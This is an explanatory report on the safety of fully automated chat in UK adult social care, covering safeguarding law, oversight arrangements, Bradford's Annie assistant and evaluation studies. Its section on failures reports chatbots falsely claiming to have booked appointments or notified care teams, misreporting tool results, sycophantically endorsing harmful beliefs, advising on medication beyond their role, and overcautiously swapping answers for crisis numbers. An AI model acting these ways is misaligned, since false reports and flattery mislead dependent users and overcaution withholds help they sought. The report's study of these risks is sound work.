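# Can fully automated chat in care services be safe without human review of each response?

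## What is fully automated chat in a care service, and what would make it safe?

Fully automated chat is a chat service whose replies reach the user without a person approving them first. Councils, care providers and mental-health services run it on websites and in messaging apps, where it answers questions about care and support at any hour. The University of Oxford's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* defines adult social care as emotional support and practical help, such as preparing food, that let people with a disability, an illness or other needs live as independently as possible. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) lists chatbots among the tools that already support the direct delivery of care, although the department adds that many providers have not yet adopted any AI.

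### Who writes to it, and why they believe the answer

The users are mostly people who need care or who give it. Gloucestershire County Council's *Adults with care and support needs* lists older and disabled people, people who have a lasting illness or need mental health support, and carers, many of whom are unpaid relatives or friends. The Local Government Association's *Bradford Council* case study notes that people often contact a council's adult social care service at a time of crisis, and that their situation is always highly personal.

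They also have reasons to trust the answers. The best British evidence comes from outside social care, from GOV.UK Chat, central government's assistant. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some people who tested it thought its answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and some thought they would spot any mistake themselves. Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes an earlier trial in which users played down the risk of error because they associated the GOV.UK brand with credibility and a duty of care. Someone who already relies on the council for their meals and washing probably has even more reason to assume that its answers are right. Some users will also not realise that they are talking to software. Research in Practice's *Artificial care and companionship*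 cites an Office for National Statistics figure that 33% of adults hardly ever or never recognise when they are using AI.

According to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, GOV.UK Chat handles the risk of error partly by linking to the official guidance and encouraging users to check answers themselves. That is a fair request to make of a taxpayer who has time to check, but much less fair for a person with dementia, or for a carer whose husband is on the floor at two in the morning. In discussions summarised by Lacey (2026) in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, council staff and suppliers raised a related doubt about consent. They suggested that agreeing to the use of AI may mean little when a person is vulnerable, reliant on the service or unsure what the AI is doing. These conditions also make it hard for the person to check an answer.

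### Adults at risk and the duty to act

Some of these users are adults at risk, meaning adults with care needs who face abuse or neglect and cannot easily protect themselves because of those needs. Under section 42 of the *Care Act 2014*, an English council with reasonable cause to suspect that an adult in its area is at risk in this sense must make enquiries, or have someone else make them, and decide whether anyone should act. This applies whether or not the council already provides the person's care. An enquiry can range from a conversation with the adult to a formal plan across several agencies, according to Plymouth City Council's *The Local Authority’s responsibilities under the Care Act 2014*.

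Abuse in the Act includes financial abuse, such as theft, fraud, or pressure over money, but there is no closed list of what counts. Hampshire Safeguarding Adults Board's *Quick Guide 1 Working with Definitions* quotes the statutory guidance, which says councils should not limit their view of what counts as abuse or neglect, because both take many forms and circumstances matter. A chat service therefore cannot use a fixed set of alarming words in place of judgement.

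In this report, a disclosure is anything a user writes that signals danger, such as suicidal thoughts, abuse, neglect, or having no food or heating. This is broader than section 42, because a man with no money for the electricity meter may be able to protect himself from abuse and still need somebody to ring him that day.

### How the service produces a reply

The chat system does most of its work in two steps, first searching and then writing a response. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, and Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes GOV.UK Chat this way.

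Staff first choose a set of approved documents, such as the council's pages on care assessments and a directory of local charities. When a user writes, software searches those documents for the passages closest in meaning to the message, even if the wording differs. It then sends a language model these passages, the designers' standing instructions, the new message and usually the earlier ones. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that GOV.UK Chat uses earlier messages as context for each answer. The model, typically a general one from a large AI company, writes a reply by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next and adding it, until the reply is complete. In fully automated chat, the reply then goes straight to the user's screen.

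Approved documents limit the errors a model can make, but the model still writes new text based on their passages instead of copying the answer. It can omit a condition, wrongly combine two rules, or produce a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement. For example, if one passage offers carers a free assessment and another offers respite care for a fee, the model could promise free respite care in a reply that reads as smoothly as a correct one.

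Better documents also cannot ensure that the service notices when a message discloses possible harm. Suppose a woman asks how to get a stairlift for her mother, and mentions in passing that her brother keeps the mother's bank card and the fridge is always empty. A search for relevant passages will return pages about stairlifts. The model may give an accurate, courteous answer about stairlifts and miss the signs of possible financial abuse and neglect. To catch such disclosures reliably, designers have to add other components. One is a risk classifier, a model that checks messages for disclosures. Another is a guardrail, a control outside the answering model that limits what it may answer, or blocks, replaces or redirects a reply.

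### Four arrangements for human involvement

Care organisations often promise to keep a "human in the loop". Lacey found wide support for the phrase, along with requests to define what meaningful review looks like in a busy workplace. A definition matters because the phrase can describe several quite different arrangements.

Human review of each response means that a person reads every drafted reply and approves, edits or blocks it before the user sees it. When staff at Bath and North East Somerset Council use Microsoft Copilot, a general AI writing tool, an officer must check every output before anyone shares or uses it, according to the council's *Use AI technologies*. The Department of Health and Social Care likewise expects a member of care staff to review any care plan that AI helps to write. Letters and care plans can wait an hour for review, but in a live chat the user has to wait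 while the reviewer reads each reply.

Under live supervision, replies go out at once while staff follow the conversations in progress, normally with software that flags the worrying ones. Staff can step in by handover, which means a member of staff takes over the conversation and receives its history. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports a close example from finance. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK regulator, gave as good practice a firm that keeps a live list of signs of vulnerability, which its chatbot uses to flag customers who may need a human adviser.

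Monitoring afterwards means that people or software examine conversations once they are over, perhaps that evening or the next month. Bradford Council does some of this for its assistant Annie, using software to summarise conversations for staff. Staff who find a problem can correct the documents or telephone the user, but they cannot take back the reply.

In the remaining arrangement, nobody reviews the conversation, even if it is logged. The result is much the same for a care provider when a resident confides in a companion app on their own phone.

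Chat is fully automated if responses are sent without a person reviewing each one, so the term covers many arrangements, from live supervision to no monitoring. They differ in how soon a person reads a dangerous message. Under live supervision that can happen within a minute or two, but without monitoring no one reads it.

### Four tasks, and what an error costs in each

Services also differ in what they do, and the cost of a mistake varies with the task.

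Giving information is the most common task and the easiest to defend. Many errors here waste the user's time or money, and the user can often recover both. Official services tend to go no further than this. GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to provide advice, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which handles care complaints, lets its assistant explain how to complain, but staff make every decision (*Introducing the new virtual assistant*). Information can still cause harm, however. The University of Oxford white paper gives the example of asking how to help someone up after a fall, where a reasonable-sounding suggestion may not be the safest one.

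Errors in sorting requests by urgency are harder to notice. If the software places an urgent request in the ordinary queue, the user receives a polite acknowledgement and may come to harm while waiting. Staff see nothing wrong because the case looks routine.

In emotional support, there is no approved document to check a reply against. When someone writes that they are a burden to everyone, the right response depends on what they mean, and a wrong one can reach a person in crisis.

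Taking actions, such as changing a care visit, differs from the other tasks because the software alters something in the world. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (2026), William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office writes that many existing chatbots mainly respond to prompts, whereas an AI agent can act on a person's behalf. The harm from an error depends on the setting. California's new law on AI in health care, which takes effect in January 2027, excludes booking and cancelling appointments from its definition of clinical decision support, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). That seems sensible for a clinic, but in home care a visit cancelled by mistake can leave a person in bed all day without food or medication.

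A single conversation can involve several of these tasks. The woman asking about the stairlift wanted information, but the service was also assessing the urgency of a safeguarding concern, although nobody had planned for it to do so.

### Measuring a check

Judging a check for disclosures takes three numbers, whether the check is a classifier or a member of staff. Sensitivity is the share of real disclosures that the check catches. Specificity is the share of conversations without a disclosure that it does not flag. The base rate is the share of all conversations that contain a disclosure, which depends on the people writing in and not on the check.

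If 10 of 100 conversations contain a disclosure, the base rate is 10%. A check that flags 8 of those 10 has a sensitivity of 80%. If it also flags 9 of the other 90 by mistake and correctly leaves 81 alone, its specificity is 90%. Staff then receive 17 flags, about half of which are real disclosures.

The same check can be applied to an invented council service, using assumed figures. The service handles 1,000 conversations a week with six replies in each, or 6,000 replies. One conversation in a hundred contains a disclosure, which makes 10 such conversations a week and 520 a year.

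| | Small example | Invented council service, one week |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Conversations with a disclosure | 10 | 10 |
| Base rate | 10% | 1% |
| Disclosures caught (sensitivity 80%) | 8 | 8 |
| Disclosures missed | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms (specificity 90%) | 9 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are real | 8 in 17 | 8 in 107 |

The check is no worse than before, but disclosures are rarer, so only about one flag in 13 is now correct. The check also misses two disclosures a week, or 104 a year.

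### Three meanings of "safe"

People who agree on every figure in the table can still disagree about whether a service that misses 104 disclosures a year is safe, because "safe" has at least three meanings in this debate.

The strictest safety standard is that no serious harm occurs. The Local Government Association comes close to this standard when it writes that auditing and summarising Annie's conversations allows the team to "ensure that nothing is missed". A service would fail the standard if a single missed disclosure ended in a death. A staffed telephone line would also eventually fail, so a council cannot use this standard to choose between the two.

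Others call a chat safe if it is no worse than the human service it replaces. Government publicity leans this way. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* compares GOV.UK Chat with "a long wait on hold to a helpline". The verdict then depends heavily on which human service is used for comparison, since it could be an experienced adviser in the morning or a recorded message at midnight. Total harm could also stay the same but fall on different people, if the software misses people who only hint that they need help and the staff used to miss people who could not get through.

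Lawyers and regulators more often ask whether the organisation has reduced the risk as far as is reasonable. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says a court hearing a claim over a chatbot's mistake would probably ask whether the business took reasonable care. It adds that how much oversight counts as reasonable is still an open question.

The invented council service can meet one of these standards and fail another. Its check catches 416 of the year's 520 disclosures, and a safeguarding lead calls the service unsafe because it misses the other 104. The contact-centre manager calls the chat an improvement, believing that the old telephone line, which closed at night, would have caught only 350, but that doesn't answer the lead's concern about the missed disclosures. Neither has discussed a second check, which somebody says would take an hour of staff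 time a day and find half of the missing 104. If that is true and the council declines to fund it, the service is better than the one it replaced but still carries more risk than is reasonable.

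## Why do care services want chat that no one checks reply by reply?

Care services get more enquiries than their staff can answer, and many people need an answer when the office is shut. A chat system can reply at any hour, to many people at once, and in languages that nobody in the office speaks. Requiring staff to review each response would remove much of this benefit, because usually nobody would be available to do it overnight. The strength of this case depends on how well lines staffed by people work now, and on what people do when they can't get through.

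### Calls that nobody answers

Staffed lines vary widely in performance. NHS 111, the English phone line for urgent health problems that are not emergencies, does well. According to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026), it received 19.9 million calls between April 2025 and March 2026. Callers abandoned 3% of them, and staff answered in 54 seconds on average. Provisional figures from NHS England (2026) for July 2026 are somewhat worse, with 4.6% of calls abandoned and an average wait of 80 seconds. Even so, a line like this gives a council little reason to want a chatbot whose replies no one checks.

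Callers who choose the mental health option on the same number go through to a local crisis team. Bagri (2025), in *Another postcode lottery?*, found that these teams answered 69% of calls in 2024/25, compared with 94% on the main line. Callers abandoned 27%. The teams answered 58% of calls in the South East and 84% in London. According to North East Londoner's *London tops NHS 111 crisis call answer times*, the average wait across England was 230 seconds by September 2025, against a target of 20, and the wait at one trust in Sussex could reach 26 minutes.

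These figures count calls, not people, so someone who hangs up twice and gets through on the third attempt adds two abandoned calls to the total. A 27% abandonment rate is still bad for a crisis line, but it does not mean that 27% of people in crisis went without help.

The performance of council phone lines can change quickly. At East Dunbartonshire Council, whose general line covers far more than social care, callers abandoned 30.6% of calls between April and June 2025 and waited nine and a half minutes on average. Within that quarter, the abandoned share fell from 40.4% to 18.7%. Leicestershire County Council's *Adult Social Care Customer Service Centre* records a fall in missed calls from 39.2% to 13.5%, while the wait dropped from 19 minutes to six. Sefton Council answered 86% of its calls in the first three months of 2026, and states that its out-of-hours team, which handles emergencies,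 answered every call. A council with a failing phone line can therefore improve the line instead of buying a chatbot.

### What callers get when somebody answers

Getting through to staff doesn't guarantee a good answer. At Hackney Council's request, Healthwatch Hackney (2025), a local body that represents people who use health and care services, tested the council's adult social care service in spring 2025. Volunteers with invented problems made 12 calls to the main number. Staff answered every first attempt within two minutes, and the volunteers mostly found them kind and patient.

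The questions staff asked were much weaker. One volunteer reported that an older person living alone had not eaten for days, and the call handler told the volunteer to fill in an online form. Another said someone might be hurt in a fall, and the handler did not ask about safety. A third volunteer's call dropped, and they spoke to two handlers about the same problem. The first told them to complete a referral form, and the second offered to complete it for them. Only half of the 12 callers received support on the phone.

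Twelve calls are too few to estimate an error rate, and the callers posed as relatives, neighbours or friends, never as the adult in need. But the calls show that a human adviser can also hear about an empty fridge and not recognise that someone may be at risk. General customer service staff answered the calls. Social care staff who rang back after an online referral usually asked better questions, and a committee paper from Hackney Council attributes the problems more to systems and processes than to individuals. Designers could make a chat system ask about safety every time, which is a fair argument for automation, but the council could also put that question on its call handlers' screens.

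### Telling a machine

Some people may also find it easier to tell a machine something shameful or frightening. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, which reports an experiment comparing a medical chatbot with a human provider, describes earlier studies in which people who believed they were dealing with a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. It also cites research suggesting that distrust of algorithms may cancel this effect where the stakes are high, as in health care. Much of the evidence comes from interviews or from settings other than medical AI.

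Interviews with young people gave similar results. In *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth*, many participants said they felt less anxious about using a chatbot than about seeing a psychotherapist, although some doubted that it could give suitable advice on sensitive problems. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure is not destigmatization*, accept that some users find AI less judgmental, but they question the optimism about this because a person can confide in software and feel just as much stigma afterwards.

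The largest figure comes from a weaker source, a survey by the price-comparison company Uswitch, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). In it, 17% of British adults, and 35% of people under 35, said they had told AI something they had never told another person. One reason, given by 12%, was that they did not want to burden the people in their lives, a worry familiar to anyone who has worked with older people. However, the better studies provide little evidence about frail or very old users.

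If people do confide more in software, the chat also becomes harder to run safely, because they will disclose more in it than they would have by phone. If the base rate of disclosures in the invented council service were 2% instead of 1%, the same check would miss 208 a year instead of 104. No member of staff would know about those 208 disclosures, though the people making them had said something difficult, perhaps for the first time.

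### Annie in Bradford

Bradford Council has put most of these arguments into practice. Its team for first enquiries about adult social care received over 4,500 calls a month, and the council thought software could share the work of signposting people to services. With Norfolk and West Northamptonshire councils and the companies CC2i and Bullet AI, it developed an assistant that is now a product called AIDA. Bradford's version is called Annie. What follows is largely the council's own account, which the Local Government Association published as a case study, and the council has every reason to present its project well.

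Bradford Council offers *Annie*, an automated chat service, for non-urgent advice. Annie answers only from council-approved content and live directories of local services. People can use it on the council's website or WhatsApp, by text or voice note, in about 40 languages. The council asks users not to enter personal details, and software removes items such as dates of birth and bank details if they do. According to Bradford Council's *Adult Services Privacy Notice*, each chat goes to Bullet and OpenAI so that the system can interpret and answer questions, and the council keeps the contents for 12 months.

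Nobody approves Annie's replies, so the council relies on other ways to bring in staff. If a user asks more than four questions, the system treats the situation as probably complex. It gives the user the front door's phone number and email address, along with a PIN that lets an adviser open the conversation and carry on without making the person repeat it. This handover is sensible for a working day, but the user has to make the call and the front door keeps office hours. A carer who reaches the fifth question late at night has to wait until it opens to give an adviser the PIN.

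The number of questions is also a poor guide to danger, because a user can mention having no food in the first message. To catch such messages, the council depends on monitoring software that flags conversations suggesting a safeguarding issue. By the time of the case study, none of the flagged messages had resulted in a safeguarding concern, but the software had identified people without food or electricity, and the council had given them food parcels. This is the best evidence in Annie's favour, though the case study does not include the number of people or the time between the message and the parcel.

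Annie has had about 50 conversations a week, which the council equates to the work of one full-time adviser. When the council followed up with users, 74% were satisfied. Those who were not usually had a situation that was too complex or wanted a service they could not get. A fifth of the use falls outside contact-centre hours, which is less than the argument about nights and weekends suggests, since a nine-to-five week leaves about three-quarters of all hours uncovered. Most people use Annie when they could have phoned instead. Some may prefer typing or need another language (people have used Annie in Hindi, Italian, Serbian, Urdu and Welsh), and others may have tried the phone first.

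The case study's dates are hard to reconcile. It reports that the councils started work in August 2024, that the system has been live with all three for six months, and that Annie launched in October 2025. Lepone (2025), in *AI chatbot to offer 24-hour adult social care support*, reported the rollout on 28 October 2025, so the October launch date is probably right and the 2024 date probably marks the start of development. West Northamptonshire seems to have launched its own assistant, Rose, earlier. *Adult social care, quality assurance and safeguarding service team privacy notice* (West Northamptonshire Council, 2025), last updated in August 2025, already describes Rose as an automated service that sends chats to Bullet and OpenAI on much the same terms as Annie.

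If Annie had been live for six months when the council gave its figures, it had handled roughly 1,300 conversations. That is enough to show that residents will use such a service and that monitoring can find some people in need, but not that serious failures are rare. The council does not claim that staff read all 1,300 conversations and found no dangerous reply. Even if they had, the true rate could still be one dangerous reply in every 430 conversations, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 1,300. The invented service, with 52,000 conversations a year, would then give about 120 dangerous replies annually.

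The lack of safeguarding concerns is even harder to interpret. Perhaps few adults at risk write to Annie, or those who do don't mention abuse, or they mention it in words that the software doesn't flag. To tell these explanations apart, staff would have to read conversations that the software didn't flag.

### What people do without such a service

A person who can't reach the council may well ask a general chatbot instead. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, which the communications regulator Ofcom published in November 2026, includes a survey of 2,081 adults in Great Britain, 64% of whom had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 25% (about 16% of all adults surveyed) had looked up medical advice, 12% had asked for personal advice, such as help with relationships, and 8% (about 5% of all adults surveyed) had used a chatbot for their mental health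 or wellbeing.

The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* gives a higher figure, with 31% of regular users turning to chatbots for personal and emotional support. But regular users are a narrower group, and the Oxford category also includes asking for help with decisions. Both surveys' respondents were internet users, so the results offer little evidence about housebound older people who have never been online.

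Ofcom's figures support the case for a council chat. A general chatbot has no approved list of Bradford's services and no adviser with a PIN, and nobody at the council will see when a user has run out of food. If people are going to type their problems into a chatbot anyway, a council can reasonably want it to be one that it controls. The comparison is limited, though, because the council's name gives its chat's answers an authority that a general chatbot's answers lack, and because the council chose to offer them.

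### From "better than nothing" to "good enough"

Supporters of automation often compare it with no service at all. That may be accurate for a carer at midnight, but many people who get no answer ring again in the morning, ask a neighbour or call 111. They know nobody has helped them yet, whereas someone who gets a fluent wrong answer may stop looking for help.

Something similar happened in Hackney, where one volunteer searched online before phoning for help with a hypothetical neighbour who was neglecting herself. Google's AI summary seemed so comprehensive that the volunteer looked no further. But a number it gave for the local safeguarding board connected to the City of London, a different authority. That mistake might have delayed help for a real neighbour by a day.

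The manager of the invented service compared the chat only with the old phone line, but the council had other options. Suppose 400 of the people behind the year's 520 disclosures would have got through on the old line, and advisers would have recognised the danger in seven out of eight of those cases. That gives 350 recognised cases, the manager's figure. The chat catches 80% of disclosures, whoever is writing.

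| Arrangement | Reach an adviser | Use the chat | Disclosures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old phone line only | 400 | 0 | 350 |
| Chat replaces the line | 0 | 520 | 416 |
| Line stays, chat serves those who can't get through | 400 | 120 | 446 |
| Better-staffed line, no chat | 480 | 0 | 420 |

Replacing the line with the chat catches 66 more disclosures. But of the 400 people who used to get through, the chat catches only 320, which is 30 fewer than the advisers did. Keeping both channels avoids that loss. Without any software, a better-staffed line narrowly beats the chat, and Leicestershire's figures suggest that much improvement is possible. The result depends heavily on how many disclosures the advisers recognised. If it was fewer than 80%, which seems plausible given the Hackney calls, the chat would do better even for people who could get through.

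People can choose between chat and the advice hub only while the council pays for both, and cheap chat makes the more expensive hub look wasteful. Bradford Council calls Annie an alternative to contacting its advice hub, while Lepone describes it as a substitute for the hub. In *Social Services*, Kinnock (2026), answering a parliamentary question on behalf of the health department, made no commitment to minimum standards for how councils handle care calls. He wrote that digital self-service frees capacity for timely assessments, and that the government would prototype national online advice to reduce "avoidable demand" on councils. Councils can use the freed capacity to help people with harder problems or to cut next year's budget.

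There is little direct evidence on whether chatbots draw people away from human help. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24. Those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice in the past month were more likely than others to have talked to friends or family, but no more likely to have seen a professional, even though they had more symptoms of depression and anxiety. This single survey can't show whether the chatbot kept them from professional care or they couldn't get it anyway, nor can it show what happens when a council cuts its phone line.

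Bradford wants to move 20% of its information and advice queries to Annie within 12 months. If that means 20% of the 4,500 monthly calls, Annie would handle about 900 queries a month, roughly four times its current use. The case study mentions no plan to cut advisers, and keeping them should make it easier for callers with complicated problems to get through. If the council later cuts adviser posts, the people most at risk will be those who can't use chat and those whom Annie sends back to the phone after their fourth question.

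## How can automated chat harm people who depend on care?

Automated chat can harm its users in at least seven ways, and only some of them involve factual errors. The woman who asked about a stairlift, for example, could get an accurate answer that left her mother in danger.

Much of the newest evidence comes from a simulation of primary care. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models as assistants that talk to patients and act for them. The researchers, who work at Amazon, generated 1,200 fictional patients and deliberately made most of the cases complicated. Another language model played each patient, with one of six personalities and a story that the assistant could learn only by asking. The assistant could read the patient's record and use 15 software tools for jobs such as booking appointments and requesting repeat prescriptions. Two models,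 Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, with 3 as a pass.

On clinical safety, the four strongest models passed 98% or 99% of conversations and the weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, passed 56%. Scores were lower on triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care and what kind), where the strongest four passed between 76% and 88% and the two weakest passed 32%. Yet every model scored at least 93% on completing what the patient asked for, so a council that judged its chat by that measure would barely notice the gap between the best model and the worst.

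These scores are somewhat uncertain because no real patients took part and the two judging models were also among the models tested, where they ranked first and second. Eight clinicians checked a sample of 75 conversations, and their average safety scores were within one point of the judging models' scores in 79% of cases, but one point can separate a pass from a failure. The judging models scored safety almost a point lower on average than the clinicians did, so the tested models may be somewhat safer than the results suggest.

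### False and outdated answers

A chat system that answers from approved documents will give outdated answers when those documents are out of date. If the council's directory still lists a lunch club that closed in the spring, the system will find the entry and recommend the club, with its opening hours. A better model would make the same mistake because it would rely on the same entry.

Models also make things up when the documents lack information. A reply about an out-of-hours team normally includes a phone number, so a model that doesn't have the number may make up a plausible one. In PatientAgentBench, the weakest models made up pharmacy details and doctors' credentials, and sometimes cited clinical trials with fake reference numbers. The strongest Claude and GPT models largely avoided this, so a council can reduce these errors by choosing its model carefully.

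The harm from a chatbot's error depends on who receives it. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a bereaved passenger about a refund, the passenger lost money. A carer given the wrong emergency number may spend the night trying to get help.

### Missed disclosures

A widower might ask the chat to cancel his meal deliveries from Friday because he won't be needing them. He may be going to stay with his daughter, or he may be planning to kill himself. A member of staff would probably ask where he was going. The chat may only explain how to cancel, because that was the request.

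Vatanparvar and colleagues found that even the weak models they tested reliably escalated obvious emergencies. The hardest cases were routine requests from people with complicated lives. For example, when someone whose record mentioned suicidal thoughts asked to change pharmacy, the models often made the change and did nothing more. The four strongest models all scored lower on purely administrative requests than on health concerns.

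The strongest models offered crisis numbers when patients stated suicidal thoughts explicitly but missed signs in the context. Some mid-ranking models also missed a meaningful fraction of explicit statements, and the weakest missed most of them. A service built on one of the best models would therefore probably respond to "I want to die" but might well miss a patient whose suicidal thoughts have to be inferred from context.

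### Agreement with a harmful belief or half a story

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. The resulting tendency to agree, known as sycophancy, becomes dangerous when the user believes something harmful.

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports an 18-month Brown University study of this and other failures. Seven trained peer counsellors instructed chatbots to follow cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment in which people learn to question unhelpful thoughts. They then tried the chatbots on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists also judged 27 simulated sessions, in which a model wrote the next reply to a real client from a published transcript.

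The researchers identified 15 risks and sorted them into five groups:

- failing to adapt to the person's circumstances
- collaborating poorly, which includes lecturing and endorsing unhealthy beliefs
- feigning empathy
- discriminating by gender, culture or religion
- handling safety and crises badly

In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born and that she was a burden. The chatbot called this "a very significant pain" and a heavy burden for her to bear. All three psychologists thought this reply, which many people would find kind, made things worse because it supported her belief instead of helping her question it, as a therapist would have.

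The study tested GPT-3.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, all of which are now several generations old, and it gives no error rates. It is good evidence that these failures can happen even with careful instructions from trained people, but we can't reliably infer from it how often current models fail in these ways.

In social care, automated chat can help someone exploit the person they care for. For example, a son might write that his mother gets muddled about money and ask how to have her pension paid into his account. He may be a devoted carer, or he may be stealing from her. A social worker would want to hear from the mother, but the chat has only the son's side, and a supportive, well-organised answer helps him in either case.

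### Reassurance that delays help

People seldom mention the most important fact first. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on four cases that each opened with a vague message. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the model offered home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When one case opened with "leg sore maybe pulled it", all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking anything that might reveal a blood clot. Later messages in that case mentioned a swollen calf and a long journey. The models responded to "chest hurt" with immediate warnings and questions, so they seem to be more cautious when the opening message is alarming.

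A short instruction to ask questions first eliminated the early advice in all 12 combinations of model and case, but it did not reliably bring out the decisive facts. In the case of a vomiting patient with diabetes who had skipped insulin, only one of the three models asked straight away about long-term illness or medication. The test illustrates the problem but is too small to measure it, with four cases and one run of each combination.

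According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), an earlier evaluation found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, gave advice that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. Hua and colleagues report that in the same evaluation, when family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the advice shifted significantly, mostly towards less urgent care. This matters for care services because relatives often write on behalf of the person who needs help. However, the evaluation resembled an exam more than an ordinary chat, which may have exaggerated the errors.

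The strongest evidence about real users comes from a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the public in the UK made medical decisions (404 Media, *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, 2026). Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any source they liked. Each had to work out what was probably wrong and what to do about it. The ten medical scenarios ranged from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain (Reuters, 2026).

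The models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. These people made no better decisions than those who searched online or relied on their own judgement. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes three reasons why users did worse than the models alone: users often didn't know what information to give, small changes in wording produced very different answers, and replies often mixed good advice with bad, which users struggled to tell apart.

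The participants acted out written scenarios. Someone who is actually breathless and frightened, with no written symptoms to copy, would probably find the task harder.

No one seems to have directly replicated the trial, which used models from 2024. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a later experiment on a different question, randomly gave some real patients access to a chatbot and found that they were less inclined to follow medical advice. This could lead some patients to avoid unnecessary treatment and others to turn down treatment they need. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, argues for teaching the public to use these tools. Lessons might help people who leave out important details, but a service for adults with dementia can't rely on such teaching.

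### Claims to have done something

A woman writes at nine in the morning that her mother's carer hasn't come. The chat replies that it has told the care team, although it has no connection to them. She believes the reply and stops ringing, and her mother stays in bed.

A model can confirm an action that no software has taken, because it writes text that is likely to come next and a confirmation usually follows a request for action. In PatientAgentBench, Qwen3-Next-80B frequently reported that it had booked an appointment or requested a prescription when it had not used the tool to do so. GPT-OSS-120B, which also scored poorly overall, rarely did this and offered the patient another route instead.

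The strongest models always used a tool before claiming to have completed a task, but they sometimes misreported what the tool had done. Some Claude models repeatedly told patients that an appointment was on 2 July when it was booked for 3 July. A housebound person who arranged transport and a companion for the wrong day could miss the appointment.

### Advice beyond the service's role

Suppose a daughter asks a council's chat whether her father can take his missed morning tablets with his evening ones. No council page covers this, but the model was trained on a lot of medical text and may answer from that. Giving the model approved documents doesn't remove what it learned in training.

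Some models in PatientAgentBench gave such directions. They told patients to pause metformin, a diabetes drug, or to stop methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, without advising them to check with a clinician. Qwen3-Next-80B did this most. GPT-5.5 declined to support a beta-blocker for a patient with asthma, because these drugs can be dangerous for people with that condition. It needed the patient's record to do this, and a council's information chat normally doesn't have that record. Without it, even an excellent model can give the father the wrong advice because it suits most people.

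Iftikhar and colleagues write that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced its helpline staff with a chatbot and suspended it days later because it encouraged unhealthy eating. According to press reports at the time, researchers had designed the chatbot, Tessa, to deliver a fixed course on body image, with replies that people had written in advance. The company that operated it later added generative AI, which allowed it to compose new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, tried Tessa and posted online that it had recommended cutting calories and weighing herself every week. The charity then took it down.

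Tessa's users had eating disorders or were at risk of them, so advice to eat less and weigh themselves could harm them, even though it is harmless to many magazine readers. Earlier testing was also a poor guide after the software change, because the safety of the prewritten replies did not show whether the new ones were safe. The problem came to light only because a member of the public exposed it.

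### Crisis messages nobody needed

Designers who worry about missed disclosures can make a system too cautious. For example, a man who has looked after his wife for six years might write that the nights are killing him and ask about respite care. A check triggered by the word "killing" then replaces the answer with a suicide helpline number. He learns nothing about respite care, and next time he may not mention how tired he is.

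The evaluation of ChatGPT Health found that the tool was often too cautious, as well as missing emergencies. *CARE-Bench* reports that it recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Making every reply more urgent would reduce the number of missed emergencies but lead to more unnecessary care.

Iftikhar and colleagues also describe how such a message can feel to the person who receives it. A simulated client wrote about rejection and about feeling lonely and depressed. The chatbot said it couldn't provide the help the client needed and suggested a mental health professional or a trusted person. One psychologist called the reply "further rejection and abandonment" and wanted the chatbot to show more compassion and give a crisis number. A service can't solve this problem by removing crisis numbers, because the psychologist objected to the way the chatbot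 ended the conversation.

There is little direct evidence that needless crisis messages drive people away. Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend giving crisis information automatically, because none of their models could reliably identify everyone at risk. This would prevent the chat from leaving out crisis information when someone needs it, but the service would still have to find out whether tired carers keep writing after they receive crisis messages they don't need.

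### What vulnerability adds

All seven failures could affect anybody, but people who depend on care are less likely to notice an error and more likely to write in ways that cause one. In PatientAgentBench, the patient's personality affected the results more than age, gender or the severity of the condition. Triage was worst when the simulated patient was terse, sceptical or stoic. GPT-5.5, one of the best models overall, varied the most, with a gap of 0.79 points on the five-point scale between its best and worst personality types. Many older people who "don't want to make a fuss" would count as stoic, and they may say they haven't been very hungry lately when they have been going without food.

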